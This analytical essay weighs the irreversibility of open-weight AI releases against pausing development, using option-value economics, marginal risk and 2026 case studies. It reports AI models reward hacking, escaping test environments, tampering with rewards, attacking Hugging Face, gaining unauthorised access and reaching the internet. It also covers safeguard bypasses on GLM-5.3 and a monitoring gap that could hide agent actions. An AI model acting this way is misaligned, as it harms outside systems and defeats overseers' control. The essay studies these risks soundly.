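The attacks were also cheap. In one experiment, a researcher gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two flaws. The model worked for eight hours and combined the flaws into an exploit. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, and the computing cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

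Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Open weights explain only part of that difference. The 64% came from misleading the model about the task, which people can also try on a hosted model, and Z.ai could perhaps have trained its model to resist this better. The 100% came from a copy that the researchers had altered so that it no longer refused, which requires the weights. Other developers published their own altered copies within days of the launch. A company that hosts a model can also start blocking a misleading prompt once it notices people using it, but Z.ai can't do that for copies on other people's machines.

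Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in people believing that open weights are dangerous. But its findings on capability broadly matched those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also tested the official version on 13 simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once. It was still well short of the best closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical.

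A better reason for caution is that models can score well by remembering code. Irregular ran another test in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source software. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. Chrome's JavaScript engine is also open source, so familiarity may have helped both GLM-5.3 and Mythos in Anthropic's test. All of these were laboratory tests, so they don't measure how often or how successfully criminals have used GLM-5.3.

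### What limits the damage

Anyone can download the weights of a large model, but not everyone can run them. Tom's Hardware points out that an altered GLM-5.3 would need an enormous amount of computing power to work at a useful level. That is a barrier for a lone amateur, but a lower one for a criminal group that can rent chips. The barrier falls as hardware gets cheaper and developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

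The need for hardware also gives governments some leverage. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are public if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Companies that rent out large clusters of chips are one plausible chokepoint, though they could do little about a model that runs on a laptop.

Published models become obsolete, too. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks when Z.ai published it in June 2026. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 had overtaken it, and by mid-September GLM-5.3 was in the lead. GLM-5.2 could still do everything it could do in June, and an attacker choosing a tool in September had little use for it only because more dangerous models were available to download.

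Better defences reduce what an old model can achieve, at least in cybersecurity. Defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once a software maker fixes a flaw and users install the fix, someone running GLM-5.3 can't exploit it. Z.ai uses a version of this point to argue for open release. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies controlling them.

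Biology offers fewer remedies of this kind. Nobody can patch the human immune system the way Google patches Chrome, and a laboratory procedure that works today will probably work in ten years. Vaccines, early detection and controls on materials all help, but they take much longer to put in place than a software patch. The danger from one released model might therefore fade within a few years while the danger from another lasts for decades, even though neither can be recalled. Irreversibility is a stronger argument for a lower bar in biology than in cybersecurity.

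### When an equal model is already public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, and finds that the research of the time was insufficient to assess that risk for several kinds of misuse. The argument has since influenced developers. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene once gpt-oss was out.

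Suppose a second company has a model with the same dangerous capabilities as GLM-5.3. If it publishes the weights, it permanently gives up control of that model. But an attacker could already download GLM-5.3, so that control was protecting hardly anyone. Existing tools unrelated to open weights also reduce the protection that control provides. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that even without models such as Mythos, researchers can already find many of the bugs those models find.

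For a company with the best model in the world, the question is how soon the weights of an equally capable model will be public. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Its estimate for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. The four-month estimate comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the seven-month estimate weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for the tests.

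Other estimates are similar. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in cybersecurity, and in May the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a lag of about four months.

On these figures, a leading developer that withholds its weights because of cyber risk delays public access to a comparable model by four to seven months. That delay can be very valuable if defenders use the time, as they did with Mythos Preview. But the benefit is much smaller than the word "irreversible" suggests, because the developer is choosing between its own irreversible release now and someone else's later. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. If they stopped, withholding would achieve far more.

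*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, and contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models to find exploits.

The marginal-risk argument is weaker when developers use it one after another. If ten successive releases were each 5% more capable than the best model then available, every developer could truthfully say that it had added very little, but together they would have raised the level of public models by 63%. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. In Meta's 2026 test for a "net new" outcome, the baseline is what people could achieve without any general-purpose AI.

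Two models can also have equal scores without being equally dangerous. If a company publishes a model that matches GLM-5.3 but runs on a laptop, it gives the same capability to many people who could not run GLM-5.3.

### What leaks through an interface

Others can copy some of a model's capability even if its developer keeps the weights private. They can do this through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Meta trained Muse Glimmer this way on the outputs of Muse Spark 1.2, and a customer can do the same with outputs collected through an interface. Hedlin suggests a legal market in which American companies with closed models would sell distillation rights to American developers of open-weight models.

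When customers use a model's answers to train another model without permission, the developer can look for suspicious patterns of requests and close accounts, but it can't take back the answers they have already saved. If they publish the new model's weights, part of the original model's capability becomes public as irreversibly as if the developer had released it.

Distillation is slower than downloading the weights because it requires a great many answers and a separate training run, and the resulting model is often weaker than the original. A developer that serves its model to customers therefore gives away much less than one that publishes the weights, but it cannot take back capabilities that others have already copied. Models that only the developer's own staff can use avoid this loss unless somebody steals the weights or the outputs.

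## The option-value argument, step by step

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but so are many sensible decisions, such as having an operation or demolishing an unsafe building. Economists have studied since the 1970s how much extra caution an irreversible choice deserves. Their answer depends heavily on what the decision-maker will learn by waiting and what would be lost in the meantime.

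### The forest and the ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wild land now or wait, when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows how much the wilderness is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, a planner who only compares the average benefit of building with the average benefit of preservation will build too often, because the comparison ignores what the planner could learn by waiting.

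The result holds even if the planner is indifferent to risk, meaning they value a 50% chance of winning 100 as much as a certain 50.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* simplifies Arrow and Fisher's argument into an example with numbers. The owner of a forest waits one period and finds out how valuable it is. Preserving the forest yields 320 in total if it is very valuable, but only 60 if it is less valuable. Clearing it yields 140 in either case.

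Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely. An owner who had to commit today to preserving the forest forever could expect (320 + 60) ÷ 2 = 190. An owner who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, and can expect (320 + 140) ÷ 2 = 230. So clearing the forest today is right only if it yields more than 230. An owner who overlooked the option to wait would clear it for anything over 190.

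Economists call the gain from waiting quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning in environmental economics. The OECD warns against treating it as a separate benefit to add to the total. It is the gain from deciding in a better way, so a correct comparison of releasing with waiting already includes it. A developer that made this comparison and then added a penalty because release is permanent would be counting the same thing twice.

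The gain disappears if the owner will never find out what the forest is worth.

### Two periods and one release decision

A developer that has finished a model is in a similar position to the owner of the forest. It can publish the weights now, or wait and decide later. Suppose there are two periods, and the developer learns for certain at the end of the first whether the model is dangerous. The decision then depends on four quantities:

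- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- B1 is the benefit to the public of having the weights during the first period.
- B2 is the benefit of having them during the second period, which stands for all later time.
- H is the total harm from publishing a dangerous model in either period, and it is larger than B2.

For simplicity, a safe model does no harm, and a dangerous one still brings its benefits. If the developer publishes at once, the expected result is:

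B1 + B2 − pH

If it waits, the public gets nothing in the first period. In the second, the developer publishes the model only if it has turned out to be safe, so the expected result is:

(1 − p)B2

Publishing at once is better when the first expression is larger than the second. Subtracting B2 from both leaves B1 > p(H − B2), so the developer should publish at once only if:

p < B1 ÷ (H − B2)

The developer is certain to lose B1 by waiting. If the model is dangerous, the developer avoids H and misses only B2. The formula gives the probability of danger at which the expected gain from waiting equals the loss of B1.

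Now suppose the developer could recall the weights. It publishes the model, learns at the end of the first period whether the model is dangerous, and withdraws it if so. By then a dangerous model has done harm h, which is much less than H. Publishing at once yields B1 + (1 − p)B2 − ph, and waiting still yields (1 − p)B2, so the developer should publish at once if p < B1 ÷ h.

If release is irreversible and the developer never learns anything, waiting is pointless. The developer chooses between publishing now and never publishing, and should publish now if B1 + B2 is more than pH.

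The table uses invented numbers, chosen only to illustrate the formulas: B1 = 1, B2 = 10, H = 1,000 and h = 50.

| Situation | Publish now if p is below | With the invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Release is irreversible, and the developer learns the truth after one period | B1 ÷ (H − B2) | about 0.1% |
| Release is irreversible, and the developer learns nothing | (B1 + B2) ÷ H | 1.1% |
| The developer can recall the weights, and learns the truth after one period | B1 ÷ h | 2% |

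Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it today has an expected value of 11 − 5 = 6, so a developer that didn't consider waiting would publish it. Waiting has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 = 9.95. The developer gains 3.95 by waiting, which is the option value. If it could recall the weights, publishing today would be worth 1 + 9.95 − 0.25 = 10.7, which is more than waiting is worth, so it should publish today.

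This is the precise form of the argument from irreversibility, and it is correct within its limits. A developer that cannot recall a model should withhold it at a lower chance of danger than one that can, about 20 times lower in this example. The prospect of learning whether the model is dangerous matters just as much as permanence. When release is irreversible, that prospect lowers the threshold for withholding from 1.1% to 0.1%.

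A developer could not apply these percentages directly, because estimates of AI risk are far too rough to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. The formulas are more useful for showing which facts should raise or lower the bar.

### What moves the bar

The factor of 20 assumes that a recall would prevent 95% of the harm. If a dangerous model did most of its damage in the first few weeks, a recall would come too late to help much. With h = 900 instead of 50, the bar for a recallable release falls to 0.11%, almost the same as for an irreversible one. Irreversibility therefore matters most when harm builds up slowly or arrives late, for example because attackers need a year to learn how to use the model.

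The bar also depends on the total harm. If software fixes cut H from 1,000 to 200, the bar for an irreversible release rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. If a rival will publish an equally capable model by the second period anyway, the developer's release adds only the harm and benefit of the first period, and the bar goes back to about 2%.

B1 depends on the length of the wait. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and the public lost very little. A developer needs only a slight suspicion of danger to justify a delay that short, if it learns something in that time. A year's delay needs a stronger reason, especially for AI models, which become outdated quickly. Suppose the total benefit is still 11, but 5 of it comes in the first period because a better model will soon replace this one. The bar then rises to 5 ÷ 994, or about 0.5%.

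The OECD discusses a study by Bulte and colleagues that tried to measure option value for tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but it made considerably less difference than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The same could easily be true of weights. A developer that underestimates H by a factor of ten will make a much larger mistake than one that estimates everything else well but leaves out the option value of a two-week delay.

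### When tests miss dangerous models

So far the developer has learned the truth for certain, which no real evaluation can provide. Suppose instead that the evaluation catches only a share, s, of dangerous models. It passes every safe model, and the developer publishes whatever passes. Waiting now yields:

(1 − p)B2 + p(1 − s)(B2 − H)

The second term covers the dangerous models that the evaluation missed. The developer publishes them a period late, and they do the same harm as before. Publishing at once is better than waiting if:

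p < B1 ÷ (s(H − B2))

A weaker test thus raises the bar, because the developer gives up the same benefit for less information.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Bar with the invented numbers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.1% |

In the last row, where s = 5%, the formula's bar of 2% is too high. At a 2% chance of danger, the expected harm of publishing is 20 and the benefit is only 11, so the developer should never publish such a model. A release has to be better than waiting and also better than never publishing, and the second condition caps the bar at 1.1% however poor the test is. The two conditions give the same bar when s is about 9%. If the test catches a smaller share of dangerous models than that, the prospect of its results no longer lowers the bar.

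False alarms also make waiting less attractive. Suppose the evaluation catches every dangerous model but wrongly rejects one safe model in ten. A developer that waits then loses all of the early benefit and a tenth of the later benefit, which doubles the bar to 0.2%.

A developer that defends a low release threshold by appealing to option value should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, and when. Some information takes little time to get. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might, and any developer with the staff and computing power can do the same. Other information will arrive too late. If the danger comes from agent software written in 2028, a six-month delay in 2026 won't reveal it, so s for that danger is close to zero. The developer may still be right to withhold the model, but the reason would be that the expected harm is too high, and the wait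 would probably have no natural end.

Withholding weights can also reduce what people learn. Outside researchers can examine published weights in ways that an interface doesn't allow, and they may find dangers that the developer's staff missed. It would be odd to publish a model to find out whether publishing it was safe, since the developer couldn't recall it. But the findings could still help people defend against that model and make the next one safer. A developer can get part of this benefit by giving selected outsiders supervised access to the weights, which raises s without publishing them.

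### When the prospect of learning is a reason for less caution

Publishing one model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, like clearing the forest in the OECD's example. Other decisions are about quantity, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit this decade. For those, the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less caution.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein found a general condition for determining whether the prospect of better information should make people more or less cautious now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich restate it in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000) for a good that may turn out to be toxic. The condition concerns how consuming slightly more today affects future welfare, and how that effect varies with people's beliefs about the toxicity. Better information makes those beliefs more extreme, in one direction or the other. People who expect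 better information should consume less today if the effect is on average worse under the more extreme beliefs, and more if it is on average better.

The release decision meets the condition for caution. A developer that has waited can use better information about the model's danger to decide whether to release, while one that has already published can do nothing with it. Better information therefore adds value only to waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a similar rule, that the case for flexibility holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. It also finds that Epstein's condition applies more widely than economists had thought, but that the case for flexibility fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

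Gollier and colleagues analyse a harder case, in which damage depends on total consumption over two periods. Here, better information has two opposing effects. It lets society choose more wisely later, so people can expect to be better off and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But it may also bring very bad news that forces society to cut back sharply, which is a reason to be careful now.

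Which effect is larger depends on the utility function, v, which gives the welfare people get from each level of consumption. Economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″ ÷ v′. They measure prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, by P = −v‴ ÷ v″. Gollier and colleagues show that better information leads to less consumption today only if P is at least 2A. For the most commonly used utility functions, this means relative risk aversion must be at most 1. Empirical estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so economists cannot assume that the condition holds.

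In one of their simulations, with relative risk aversion at 0.5, first-period consumption falls from 10 to 4 as the expected information improves from none to the highest level they tested. If society also cannot remove the toxic substance faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. With relative risk aversion at 2 and without that constraint, better information raises consumption. With the constraint, the overall effect can go either way, because irreversibility still favours caution but the other effects oppose it.

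A version of this argument applies to open-weight AI releases, each of which adds to a stock of capability that anyone can use. Suppose a developer plans to publish several mildly risky models and expects to learn within a year how well society copes with them. It might reasonably publish more this year, because it can hold back next year if society copes badly. This works only if restraint next year can make up for releases this year. It cannot make up for releasing a single model that would enable a catastrophe on its own, which is the kind of model frontier safety frameworks mostly address.

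Kolstad reached the opposite of the usual result in 1996 by assuming that the precaution itself is hard to reverse. A company that buys pollution controls and then learns that the pollution is fairly harmless cannot immediately get rid of the equipment. In Kolstad's model, as Gollier and colleagues describe it, society must control emissions next period at least as much as it does today, so strong early precautions are no longer the best policy.

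### When waiting is irreversible too

The formulas for release assume that a developer loses only one period's benefit by waiting. Anyone who thinks withholding the weights does permanent damage will reject this assumption, which is the most important one to get right.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. A student who could not use a model this year cannot get the year back. If that counted as irreversible, every choice would be, and the word would no longer help anyone decide. B1 already covers losses of this kind. The objection depends on the stronger claim that waiting now makes the world worse later, even if the developer eventually publishes.

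The OECD finds the same structure in climate policy. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming that continues in the meantime is also irreversible. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that society should start with a smaller investment if it might be unable to reduce it later, and a larger one if it might be unable to increase it later. If both changes might be impossible, the best starting investment can be either smaller or larger.

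*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the related point that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay sometimes means missing an important opportunity altogether. This is easy to add to the formula. Let L be the permanent loss that the developer expects one period's delay to cause. It should then publish at once if:

p < (B1 + L) ÷ (H − B2)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that delay leads to a permanent loss as bad as the harm from a dangerous release. L is then 1% of 1,000, or 10, and the bar rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. A small chance of disaster from delay is therefore enough to cancel most of the effect of irreversibility. Anyone who treats a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from release as a serious reason to withhold a model has to treat a 1% chance of catastrophe from delay as a serious reason to publish it.

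The commonly cited harms of withholding weights contribute to L to different degrees. Withholding mostly delays outside research. If researchers can study the weights next year, they lose a year's work on that model, which belongs in B1. The loss becomes permanent if they would have found a flaw that the developer instead builds into its next three models.

Dependence on other developers' models lasts longer, because a company that has built its products on one model has to spend money to switch. But a case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to say what withholding weights contributes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Adnkronos' *Meta* reports that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because American models were strictly limited in cybersecurity use. A capable model that arrived a month later would have been too late to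 help.

That is a real drawback of restricting models, and it affected a defender. But the limits were on which requests the American models would carry out, and a developer can relax those limits for a trusted security team without publishing any weights. The defender also got what it needed from the Chinese model. American developers might reasonably worry that defenders will come to rely on Chinese models routinely, but no single American release would decide whether that happens.

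### Zuckerberg's case against waiting

Concentrated power would cause the most serious permanent loss. If one company or government gained enough of an advantage from AI, others might never be able to catch up, and publishing an old model's weights ten years later would not help them. Zuckerberg makes this argument in an August 2026 essay, writing that although releasing capable models has risks, the most dangerous scenario for humanity's control over AI would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". They would be moving toward a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that no other system could check.

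He illustrates the argument with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks cybersecurity works the same way, because widely available AI would help people find and fix the flaws in every system.

He also thinks a two-month lead in AI is extremely valuable, and that a policy that slowed American releases by even one month could put American leadership at risk. He argues that falling behind would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting problem for national security than any specific danger that arises along the way. On this view, L in the formula is large and grows quickly.

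Part of this argument is about access rather than weights. Zuckerberg fears a laboratory keeping a model for its own staff, but selling access to millions of customers is quite different, even if the laboratory still withholds the weights. His own main plan is to offer people personal agents, many of them free, which Meta could run on its own computers. If the aim is for everyone to have a superintelligent lawyer, people could use one through an interface without having the weights.

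Published weights spread power in a way that an interface does not, because an interface leaves the company in control, as Anthropic's customers found when they lost Fable 5 in June. How much the weights spread power depends on who has the hardware. Zuckerberg himself worries that a self-improving AI could get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. Last year's weights would be little defence against such a system. He proposes that companies build a great deal of computing capacity and use most of it for people's own goals, which they could do without publishing weights.

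The argument about American leadership is an even weaker case for releasing weights. The foreign laboratories that Zuckerberg wants to slow down with export controls on chips could download the weights too. He says that competitors already copy innovations within months, and publishing the weights would make that easier. He could reply that America gains more from having the whole world build on its models than it loses by helping its competitors. That may be true, but those gains concern market share and influence over many years, and they don't show that delaying one model by a month would do lasting damage. Zuckerberg also accepts that if American laboratories were more than a few months ahead, taking longer to reduce new risks might be safer.

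Zuckerberg's argument is weaker for biology. The lawyers balance each other because each side in court has one, but access to the model that helped design an engineered virus does not protect a person infected with it. He says there are few precedents for judging the risk, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them. He would restrict the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

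This is a reasonable plan for a model that the developer can withdraw. With the invented numbers, it justifies publishing if the chance of danger is below 2%. But a developer that has published the weights cannot make the most important adjustment, which is to withdraw them, so the bar for its decision is 0.1%, plus whatever it can justify by pointing to L. The same problem affects a more general defence of openness, which depends on society being able to end an experiment. The Week's *Meta* summarises a National Review piece in which Adam Thierer welcomed Zuckerberg's optimism and asked why society should not allow experimentation and address issues as they arise.

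Several critics agreed that concentrated power is dangerous but objected to Zuckerberg as the person to oppose it. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with him about open models, but blames him more than anyone for turning an open web into closed platforms, and notes that he discovered the problem just as Meta was losing the AI race. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* reports that over the previous year or so Meta had turned towards models it could keep proprietary and charge for. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) adds that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

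Meta's motives don't make the argument wrong, but they matter to anyone relying on Meta's estimates, because nobody can observe L directly. A company that profits from publishing has a reason to think delay is disastrous, and one that sells access has a reason to think it does little harm, so the formula can support either position if each company chooses its own value for L.

A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) raised a more substantial objection. He agreed that shared access to open-source AI helps protect systems such as voting and public benefits from attack, but said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open. Copies of one company's model may share the same flaws and habits, so they are not independent checks, however many there are. Zuckerberg similarly hopes for several leading laboratories whose models have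 different values. Such a balance depends on how many organisations can train a strong model, which one more release from Meta may do little to change.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejected the choice altogether. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he called on governments to help bring about a pause in the development of advanced AI. If nobody built a superintelligence, nobody could monopolise it, and L would shrink along with H. But a pause would need agreement between governments, which a developer deciding about a finished model today can't assume.

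Concentrated power is therefore a good reason to think L is above zero, but a weak reason to think it is large for any particular model. One developer's delay of a few months rarely determines whether power becomes concentrated, particularly while others are publishing strong models. The exception would be a developer that was far ahead of everyone and kept its model entirely private. Its delay could be irreversible, but its model would probably also be the most dangerous one to publish. L and H would both be very large for that developer, and the formula gives no clear answer without estimates that nobody can make with confidence.

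For other developers, the calculation supports withholding weights at a lower risk threshold than if they could recall them, as long as they expect to learn something and the wait is short. It doesn't establish when development should stop. The 2% in the example is the threshold for releasing a model that the developer could recall, and training a model that is kept internal has different benefits and harms. The same figure could reasonably be used for stopping development only if a developer that saw signs of danger could halt its work as easily as the hypothetical developer can withdraw its weights.

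## Whether development can be paused and resumed

A developer can stop a training run within minutes and continue it later, because training software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The developer can also undo part of a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview, during training, writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They saw this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn its training reward without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habit began, changed the training tasks and resumed the run.

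A developer can pause training and resume it later from a checkpoint, but nobody could do the same with published weights. The argument's second premise, that development can be paused and resumed, is therefore true as a matter of engineering, but a checkpoint restores only the model.

### What a pause leaves in place

A developer can easily reverse its decision to train a model, but it often cannot reverse the consequences of that training. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its AI agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI could stop the agents, but stopping them did not undo what they had already done to other people's systems.

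A pause also leaves the existing weights in place. A company that means to resume has to keep its checkpoints, which are what a thief would want. Staff may keep using the latest finished model unless the pause covers use as well as training.

Knowledge is even harder to take back. Competitors can apply any method the company has published, and researchers who have worked out how to produce a dangerous capability still know how after training stops and may take that knowledge to another employer. Anthropic treats the spread of knowledge as a real risk. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in late 2026, Anthropic removed details that it said could accelerate other AI developers.

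A pause does preserve the choice of whether to make the model more capable, and it leaves time to fix problems first. That is worth having, but a pause in training only keeps the danger from growing, whereas the imaginary recall of published weights in the previous section ended the harm from a dangerous model.

### What a developer learns by continuing

A respectable safety argument for a high threshold for stopping development is that some dangers are hard to study without capable models. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks paired with software that rewards the model for success. These environments rewarded cheating, or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's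 public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic learned that cheating in training can make a model willing to do serious harm elsewhere, and it could hardly have learned this if all training had stopped.

A little algebra shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a developer will eventually deploy any model that passes its tests, and a dangerous model that slips through does harm K. Another period of development raises the share of dangerous models that the tests catch from s₀ to s₁, but a dangerous model does harm d during that period. On safety grounds alone, continuing is better than stopping if:

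(s₁ − s₀) × K > d

The chance that the model is dangerous cancels out, because both sides of the comparison apply only if it is. If K is 1,000 and the tests improve from catching 50% of dangerous models to 60%, continuing is worthwhile as long as d is below 100. If nobody acts on the findings, s₁ equals s₀ and the argument justifies no harm.

Developers do not always act on findings. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

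The formula also has to be applied to each piece of work separately. If a developer can learn as much from a small experiment as from a huge training run, and at less risk, the value of learning is no reason to do the huge run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, keeping its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. The need for safety information therefore justifies continued research much more readily than continued scaling.

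### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted development during 2026. The table lists the main cases, drawing on Anthropic's account, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and reports by Help Net Security and The Tribune.

| Developer and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty RL environments were arriving faster than staff could check them | All changes to the RL environments used in production | About a month |
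| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | RL training of the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and training in higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments, with some still paused on 31 August |
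| OpenAI, September | A research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September and has since resumed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, and that it had barred internet access in the meantime. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

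These cases are good evidence that a developer can stop and start again, but weaker evidence that it will restart only when that is safe, because each company judged for itself when it was ready. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

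The pauses were also partial. The essay *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that in the summer each company stopped only the parts of its work that it couldn't trust. That may be sensible. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than accepting a fixed delay. By that measure, outsiders can't tell whether 11 days was enough without knowing what standard OpenAI had to meet.

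A stop threshold is supposed to work before anyone gets hurt, and the record so far is mixed. Three of the four pauses in the table came after a model had already acted outside its limits. Astra, however, had no part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI delayed it on evidence of what it could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber concerns. But the delay came a few weeks after the attack, so it is hard to know whether the same test results would have slowed OpenAI if the attack hadn't happened.

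Astra's rating did not lead to a lasting halt either. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, judged its new safeguards sufficient, and went ahead with the release, as its rules allowed.

Anthropic's actions in the spring are better evidence of precaution. Besides freezing its RL environments, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic did this months before it disclosed its July incidents, largely because it thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It gave up a lot to do this, though much of what it gave up was product work rather than the development of more capable models.

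### Whether a developer would choose to pause

The option to pause development is valuable only if a company is prepared to use it. A company that pauses while its competitors continue falls behind them, and it may also doubt that pausing makes anyone safer.

Anthropic promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that unconditional pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, partly, Axios reports, because of what would happen if one developer paused and others did not. The pledge was less binding than it sounded, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

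In place of the pledge, Anthropic now relies more on public plans and regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, says the new policy includes a list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic says that missing these goals would reflect poorly on it, but that they are not hard commitments.

The invented numbers from the previous section show why willingness matters so much. Let h, still 50, now be the harm a dangerous model does before its developer stops work on it, and H, still 1,000, the harm if development carries on. B1 and B2, the benefits in the first period and afterwards, are still 1 and 10. If q is the chance that the developer really does stop when it sees the danger, it should carry on without a precautionary pause only if the chance of danger satisfies:

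p < B1 ÷ (qh + (1 − q)(H − B2))

A developer that is certain to stop can continue development until the chance of danger reaches 2%. That threshold falls to 0.7% if the developer is 90% likely to stop, and to 0.2% if it is 50% likely, which is close to the 0.1% threshold for an irreversible release. A small doubt about whether the developer would stop therefore removes most of the justification for a high threshold.

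There is some evidence about q, though nobody can measure it. The 2026 pauses support a higher estimate for both companies, but the loss of Anthropic's pledge supports a lower one. A year-long pause would be a much harder test, because the 2026 pauses were short and neither company had to give up its place among the leaders.

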